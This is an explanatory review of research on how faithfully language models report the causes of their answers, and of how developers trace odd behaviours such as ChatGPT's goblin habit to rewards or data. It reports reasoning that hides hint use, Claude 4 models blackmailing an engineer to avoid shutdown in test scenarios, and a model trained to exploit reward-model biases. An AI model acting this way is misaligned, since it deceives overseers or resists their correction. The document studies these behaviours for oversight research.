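Asking the model is the easiest way to trace an answer, but its account can be wrong even when the answer is right. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had carried the 1 when it added 36 and 59, but its attribution graph showed a different method. Lindsey and colleagues also traced the answer in the conversation where they asked for this explanation, and found the same features as when the model was given the sum alone.

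Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model learning to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and it learned to add through whatever weight changes made its predictions more accurate. Ordinary training does not force the model's explanations to match how it adds.

Haiku's explanation came after the answer, so it could not have influenced the answer. Many newer models write out their reasoning before answering, in a text called a chain of thought. This text becomes part of the input for the tokens that follow, so it can affect the answer, but it may still leave out something else that affected it.

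A model might describe a general tendency in its behavior, name the factor behind one answer, or name the training document it learned from. These are separate abilities, but the model could fake any of them with a plausible guess based on what it has read about people and AI systems, so a test needs to control for such guesses.

| What the model reports | How researchers can check it | Control for a plausible guess |
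|---|---|---|
| A tendency | Observe many of its choices | Ask a model without the tendency, or ask about AI systems in general |
| The factor behind one answer | Change the factor and run the model again | Have another model make the same prediction |
| A training document | Plant facts with a known source | Use document labels that the question does not give away |

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

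In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) inserted hints into multiple-choice questions and, when a hint changed a model's answer, checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a long explanation may still be incomplete. When reinforcement learning increased the models' use of hints, their reasoning mentioned that use less than 2% of the time.

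Young ran a similar test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and six types of hint. Each hint pointed to a wrong option. One type cited a Stanford professor, another claimed that the model had chosen this option in a previous conversation, and another displayed an answer key. The models switched to the hinted option 10,276 times. In 69.7% of these cases, Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the model's reasoning showed that its answer depended on the hint.

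Young also graded the reasoning with a keyword search, followed by a panel of three other models for unclear cases. A separate keyword search covered the final answers. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Reasoning acknowledges the hint, Claude's judgement | Reasoning acknowledges the hint, keywords and panel | Final answer mentions the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | 5.3% |
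| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | 29.8% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of the 12 models by Claude's judgement and first by keyword search. When a hint gives a professor's opinion, for example, the keyword search counts any mention of the professor, while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning relied on that opinion. For that type of hint, the overall rate was 53.9% by Claude's judgement and 97.3% by keyword search.

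The rate for DeepSeek-R1 also varies between studies. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that it described a cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Young's 74.8% is nearly twice the figure from Chen, Benton and colleagues. Young used more explicit hints and broader judging criteria, and the model may have changed between the studies. A single percentage is therefore weak evidence of how honest a model's reasoning is in general.

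The last column matters to anyone who sees only the final answer. GPT-OSS-120B almost always mentioned the hint in its reasoning and never in its answer. Young describes this as suppression, but the prompt told the models to select exactly one option, which gave little reason to discuss hints in the answer.

How often models acknowledged a hint also varied widely with the type of hint. By Claude's judgement, they acknowledged a hint about their own supposed earlier answer in 35.5% of cases, and a hint presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key in 79.4%. Young suggests that models are worse at reporting social pressure than rule-breaking. If so, their reports are least informative about some of the most ordinary influences in a conversation.

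These tests count only cases in which the hint changed the answer, so they leave out those in which the model's learned knowledge would have led it to choose the same option without the hint.

Planted hints are also unusual, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found similar problems without them. Models sometimes gave the same answer to two opposite questions, with different reasoning each time. A model might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when asked the reverse. Something other than the stated reasons probably favoured "yes", though the test does not show what.

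### Predicting what would change the answer

Researchers can also ask a model whether a particular edit to the prompt would change its answer, then make the edit. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) included this in a set of tests for 18 models. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both correctly answered 623 to a school maths problem. After the researchers added a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten runs and Gemini in all ten. When asked separately, both said that the statement would not change their answer.

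Raw accuracy can be misleading in such a test. If edits change only 5% of a model's answers, the model can score 95% by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtracted from each model's accuracy the accuracy of a simple rule based only on how often that model's answers change. By this measure, current models had some skill but were far from perfect, and stronger models did not consistently do better.

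An edit can also reveal the cause of a naturally occurring mistake. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code. The function call randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11, but in 26 of 30 responses the model gave a wrong range, such as 2 to 9. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 responses. The names had evidently misled the model, so it would have to mention them to explain its answer accurately.

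Karvonen and colleagues then trained models to predict the results of such experiments on their own responses. The models improved on new cases, including prompts from a different source, and on questions with planted hints, which were not part of the training. Training them to explain their behaviour freely gave weaker and mixed results. This is a serious limitation because a free explanation could identify a cause that nobody had considered, while a yes-or-no prediction requires someone to suggest the right edit first, and that person could simply test the edit.

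The model's better predictions may come from learning how language models in general respond to edits, rather than from self-knowledge. Researchers usually control for this by training a second model on the first model's behaviour. If the second model predicts just as well, the comparison hasn't shown that the first has any advantage in explaining itself.

The evidence conflicts on whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than other models can. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that trained models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of Qwen3-8B and one of Llama-3.1-8B to predict what Qwen would do after an intervention. The Qwen copy predicted better for two kinds of intervention.

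| Model making the prediction | Exactly right after removal of a hint | Exactly right after replacement of an activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Zeng and colleagues found that models had no consistent advantage in predicting their own behaviour. A trained Qwen model could estimate how often an edit would change Llama's answer better than Llama itself could, although Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B did have an advantage on their own behaviour. Differences in the tasks may explain the conflict with Li and colleagues, who used one simple hint format, while Zeng and colleagues covered maths, code, safety and fairness with many kinds of edit. Results from hints do not always carry over to other questions. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method by Hase and Potts (2026) that gained 35 percentage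 points on hint questions but only 2 on more general ones.

The advantage may also depend on having similar activations rather than on being the same model. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained models to describe what activates individual features of Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 and the older Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, a difference within the margin of error. Qwen scored 70.3.

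Even a clear advantage would not prove that a model can inspect the causes of its answers, because it might instead work out what it would answer without the hint and compare the two answers, as a researcher could by running it twice. Models can learn to predict the effect of some changes, but there is little evidence for trusting what a model without that training says about why it gave a particular answer.

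### Describing a learned tendency

The evidence is better for tendencies that researchers have deliberately taught. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of risky or cautious choices. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models could then say whether they were risk-seeking or risk-averse. No text in their training data or prompt described them that way, so they could not have copied the description. But training on risky choices may also have made a model more likely to call itself risk-seeking without examining itself.

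Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models could report something more exact. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom made one type of decision. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100, and the character preferred the option with the higher total:

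total = sum of weight × value over the five attributes

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without stating the weights. They then had each model make new choices and used those choices to estimate the weights it had learned. In separate conversations, they asked each model how heavily it weighed each attribute. The table shows the correlation between the reported and learned weights.

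| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, never trained on the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training in self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models are the control. Because the weights were random, knowing that most people like high ceilings barely helped in guessing them. The models also couldn't infer the weights from their own choices, which were not in the prompt. For the last row, the researchers trained each model on the correct weights of half the characters and tested it on the other half, so it had not just memorised the numbers. Correlations of 0.54 and 0.74 mean the reports accounted for about 29% and 55% of the variation in the weights.

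Self-report training also helped with 100 new characters, for whom the models relied on preferences they already had. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This result is harder to interpret because those preferences were not random, so a model may have become better at stating what such a character would plausibly want. Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected in any of the experiments.

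An accurate weight still does not explain a particular choice. Suppose Macbeth's weight for ceiling height is 90, the largest of the five. If two flats have equally high ceilings, ceiling height adds the same amount to both totals and cannot have decided between them. Someone who knows all the weights and both flats' attributes can calculate what decided the choice, but they are inferring it from the model's general tendency rather than from anything the model reported about that decision.

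Models can also describe a tendency correctly but give the wrong cause. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a model that had learned to switch to French whenever a certain marker appeared. Reports from such models often identified the behaviour but gave a made-up trigger, such as the user greeting the model in Spanish. An auditor relying on that report would learn that the model sometimes switches to French but would look for the wrong trigger.

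The evidence is much weaker for tendencies that nobody deliberately planted. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort (2026) asked models how often they would behave in certain ways, such as giving in to pushback or misusing a tool, and compared their predictions with their behaviour in nine evaluations. The correlation was 0.04, rising to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items. When Blandfort asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28. Other models' answers about themselves also predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own answers did. The models seem to have drawn on a general idea of how AI assistants behave, though they predicted less harmful behaviour for themselves than for an AI agent in general.

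This control would be useful in many other studies of self-report. Without it, a model's correct report that it sometimes gives in to pushback looks like self-knowledge, even if the model would describe any assistant the same way.

### Citing the training document

An ordinary model has little basis for naming the document that taught it a fact, because its training text does not consistently link facts to sources. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, added this link. They built 100,000 documents from facts about fictitious people, with each fact in only one document, and gave every document an identifier. They then trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, in two stages:

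1. The model trained on all the documents, with the identifier repeated after every sentence.
2. It trained on questions about half the documents, and learned to give the answer followed by the identifier.

The test used questions about the other half. When the model answered correctly, it also gave the right identifier 47.3% of the time. The software allowed only identifiers that existed, but with 100,000 to choose from, a random pick would almost never be right.

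The identifiers contained the first three letters of people's surnames, so the model might have guessed them from the question. To check this, Khalifa and colleagues compared 352,000 pairs of questions about different people with the same surname. The model's ten most likely identifiers for the two questions had an average overlap of only 0.08, where 1 would mean identical lists. The model was also right 39.8% of the time when the identifiers were random eight-digit numbers, which it could not have guessed from a name.

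The repeated identifiers increased the amount of training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Placing the identifier only once, at the end, did less damage, but it worked only if the model recited the rest of the document before citing it. The model also needed to see several versions of each document with the sentences reordered. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) extended the approach with training tasks that link content to identifiers in both directions, which raised the precision and recall of citations by up to 32 percentage points compared with only adding identifiers to the text.

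In the test by Khalifa and colleagues, a correct citation identifies the document the model learned the fact from, because no other document contained it. Real facts often appear in many documents, so a model could learn to cite one that supports its answer but did not contribute to it.

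## Developers' investigations of deployed models

Developers of commercial models have records that outside researchers usually lack, including the training data, scores from reinforcement learning, copies of the model saved during training, and usage logs. When a model behaves oddly, its developers can search these records for the cause.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such search. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked how often it used certain words and phrases. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked OpenAI to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.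 The timing suggests that something about GPT-5.1 was responsible, but OpenAI says the pattern may have started earlier.

The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that mentions of "goblin" were concentrated in responses from "Nerdy", a personality ChatGPT users could choose for the model. These made up only 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions, which is almost 80 times as many per response, on average, as in other responses.

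This correlation has more than one possible explanation. OpenAI thinks part of the habit came from the Nerdy personality's prompt, which told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. People who choose a nerdy personality may also ask more questions about fantasy games. The figures are evidence that the model had not simply picked up an internet trend, because a trend should have affected all personalities more evenly.

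### Comparing the rewards

OpenAI's models had mentioned goblins and gremlins more often over several releases, so the company suspected that the cause was the training that taught models to adopt a personality. Its researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to examine answers the model generated during reinforcement learning. They compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets they examined.

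Even a slight preference in a reward can produce a habit. Suppose a model writes four answers to a question, and the reward is 0.8 for the one that mentions a goblin and 0.6 for each of the others. Many reinforcement learning methods subtract the average, here 0.65. The goblin answer then gets +0.15 and becomes more probable, while the others get −0.05 and become less probable. These small changes add up over many thousands of questions.

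The comparison of rewards is better evidence than the usage figures because it holds the task constant, but the rest of the answer can still differ. An answer with a goblin may be more playful throughout and may have scored higher for that reason. Replacing only the word "goblin" and scoring the same answer again would separate the effect of the word from that of the playfulness. OpenAI does not report such a test or say how much higher the scores were.

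### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the model also mentioned goblins without it. To find out why, the researchers tracked how often the model mentioned goblins with and without the prompt during training. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. If mentions tripled with the prompt, they would also roughly triple without it, even if they started out much rarer.

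OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour. This inference is also based on correlation, so some other change during training could have raised both rates. Training the model without the Nerdy reward would test the inference directly.

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop that could have spread the habit further:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
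2. Some of the high-scoring answers contain creature words.
3. The model uses these words more often in the answers it generates.
4. Developers use some of those answers as examples for fine-tuning.
5. Fine-tuning makes the words more likely again.

A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The search does not show how much these examples added to the effect of the reward.

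### The fixes and what they tested

After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins and gremlins less often. Retiring the personality changed how people used the model, not its training. The drop therefore shows that the personality had been bringing out the habit, but it can't show where the model learned it.

GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy option, yet it mentioned these creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. This is good evidence that the habit had become part of the model's weights and no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt. GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company could only add an instruction to the prompt in Codex. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, OpenAI told the model never to talk about such creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the request.

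For future training, OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered out data containing creature words. OpenAI reports no results for a model trained after these changes, so the causal claim has not yet been tested in the most direct way. Because OpenAI made both changes, a later model without the habit would not show which change mattered.

### A cause that is not a document

Most attribution methods score training examples, but the cause OpenAI identified was a reward rule for scoring answers. Many of the mentions of goblins in the fine-tuning data may have been products of the habit, since the model wrote them itself, but a search of the data would make them look like its source. Removing any one of them would change very little because the others are redundant with it, and removing all of them would leave in place the reward that led the model to produce them.

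A researcher could instead try to find the rewarded answers that taught the habit. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested this by using reinforcement learning to teach a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a behaviour with a known cause. Gradient methods appeared to find the responsible training steps, but ranking the steps by gradient size alone, ignoring the behaviour, did 4.2 to 4.5 times better than chance and matched or beat the best targeted method in two of three training runs. After correcting for how fluent the answers were, the scores for individual answers changed from one run to the next, and even when the model generated a new set of answers. A single run of such a method on the goblins would therefore have been weak evidence.

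### Replies in the wrong language

In another case, researchers did trace a fault to training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or other languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes the problem but doesn't name a cause. Three months later, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) explained how researchers had found one.

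Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that uses two modified copies of the model. One turns an activation into a short text explanation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that text. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not require the explanation to be true, and explanations often contain invented details. One, for example, quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a passage in which it did not appear. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur over many tokens and check them in other ways.

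A user who was drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room wrote to the model in English, and it replied in Russian. Russian appeared in the explanations before the model had reached the word "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. In five conversations, each with a switch to a different language, that language appeared in the explanations long before the model used it. The model seemed to have inferred that the user was not a native English speaker.

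This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that someone had translated foreign-language prompts in the fine-tuning data into English but mistakenly left the replies in the original language. A model can reduce its loss on such pairs by guessing the original language from slight clues in the English. The researchers later found training data that matched this description.

The match is stronger evidence because the researchers had predicted it. Anthropic goes further in its online summary, writing that these data caused the behaviour. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not describe retraining the model without the faulty pairs, the test that would establish this.

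### When the cause is missing data

Some developers' explanations are much looser. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this largely to gaps in safety training, which left the model to fall back on what it had learned in pre-training about how AI systems behave. They think it most likely learned this from science fiction. Grosse and colleagues had also found that the passages that most influenced a model's answer about being shut down were mostly fiction.

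Kutasov and colleagues trained models on new documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, along with stories in which AI systems behave well. The best version lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This shows that such texts can change the behaviour, but not what originally caused it, and no experiment removed the science fiction from the training data.

The other half of the explanation is that safety training for Claude 4 consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, while the blackmail tests gave the model tools and let it act by itself. Adding tool descriptions to the safety training substantially reduced the bad behaviour, even though the tools were of no use for the requests. An attribution method can only score examples that are in the training data, so it would not reveal that relevant examples were missing.

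### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check very little of the goblin investigation. They can count creature words in the output of different models, and they can compare GPT-5.5 with and without the anti-goblin instruction in Codex, because OpenAI published a command that removes it. They would need ChatGPT's usage logs to confirm the 66.7% figure, and the training outputs and their reward scores to confirm the 76.2% figure. The wrong-language replies are even harder to check, because they came from early versions of Opus 4.6 and only the final version is public.

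Official disclosures don't fill the gap. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 runs to eight pages. It gives the amount of data as "more than 10 trillions tokens" of text and more than a billion images. The sources are:

- public datasets, including the web archive Common Crawl
- pages that Anthropic's own crawler collected between March 2024 and July 2026
- licensed and other private datasets
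- conversations from users who allowed it or sent feedback
- text and images generated by AI models, some of them unreleased Anthropic models
- physical texts that Anthropic acquired.

The entry for the most relevant websites lists types of site, such as technical documentation and mathematics, and domain endings such as .com and .org. The summary does not list documents or provide anything to search. Anthropic mentions prompts and preference data for reinforcement learning but does not describe the reward signals. Readers could not detect a set of badly translated prompts or a reward that favours goblins from a summary like this.

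Access to a model's activations can partly make up for this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested automated investigators on the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that puts chocolate in recipes. The model had learned about supposed biases of reward models from synthetic documents about an invented academic paper, and further training taught it to exploit those biases. The investigators had to discover that the model knew about them. Anthropic reports that investigators using natural language autoencoders succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without seeing any training data, compared with less than 3% for those using other tools. Outsiders can use the method only on models whose weights are public.

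More data did not always help either. Investigators who could search only the pre-training text, which contained the synthetic documents, did better than those who could search everything. The second group assumed that the problem came from the later stages of training and mostly looked there.

### A complete trace in an open model

Ai2, the institute behind OLMoTrace, releases the training data, code and intermediate versions of its OLMo 2 models, so outsiders can trace an unwanted behaviour to the data and test the link by retraining. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) did this for a fault that nobody had planted. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model normally refused harmful requests, but it complied about 7% of the time when the request also included a harmless instruction, such as a 50-word limit.

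The version from before the last stage they studied almost never did this. That stage used 378,341 pairs of answers and trained the model to prefer one answer in each pair. Xiao and Aranguri traced the fault in four steps:

1. For prompts that showed the fault, they ran the new and the old response through the earlier version and subtracted the average activations. Averaging these differences gave a direction for the unwanted change.
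2. For each training pair, they subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the preferred one.
3. They ranked the pairs by how closely their direction matched that of the unwanted change.
4. They altered 30,000 of the pairs, about 8% of the data, and repeated the training stage.

In some of the pairs linked to the fault, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. An automated process had chosen the preferred answers using scores from another language model. Removing the 30,000 pairs reduced harmful responses by 63%, and swapping their preferred and rejected answers reduced them by 78%. Removal is the better measure of how much the fault depended on these pairs, because swapping also teaches the model to refuse.

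The ranking cost about $30 in computing time and worked better than both a gradient method, which cost $320, and having a language model judge every pair, which cost $500. Retraining was harder because each test meant repeating the whole training stage, so Xiao and Aranguri examined only one of the several unexpected behaviours they had found.
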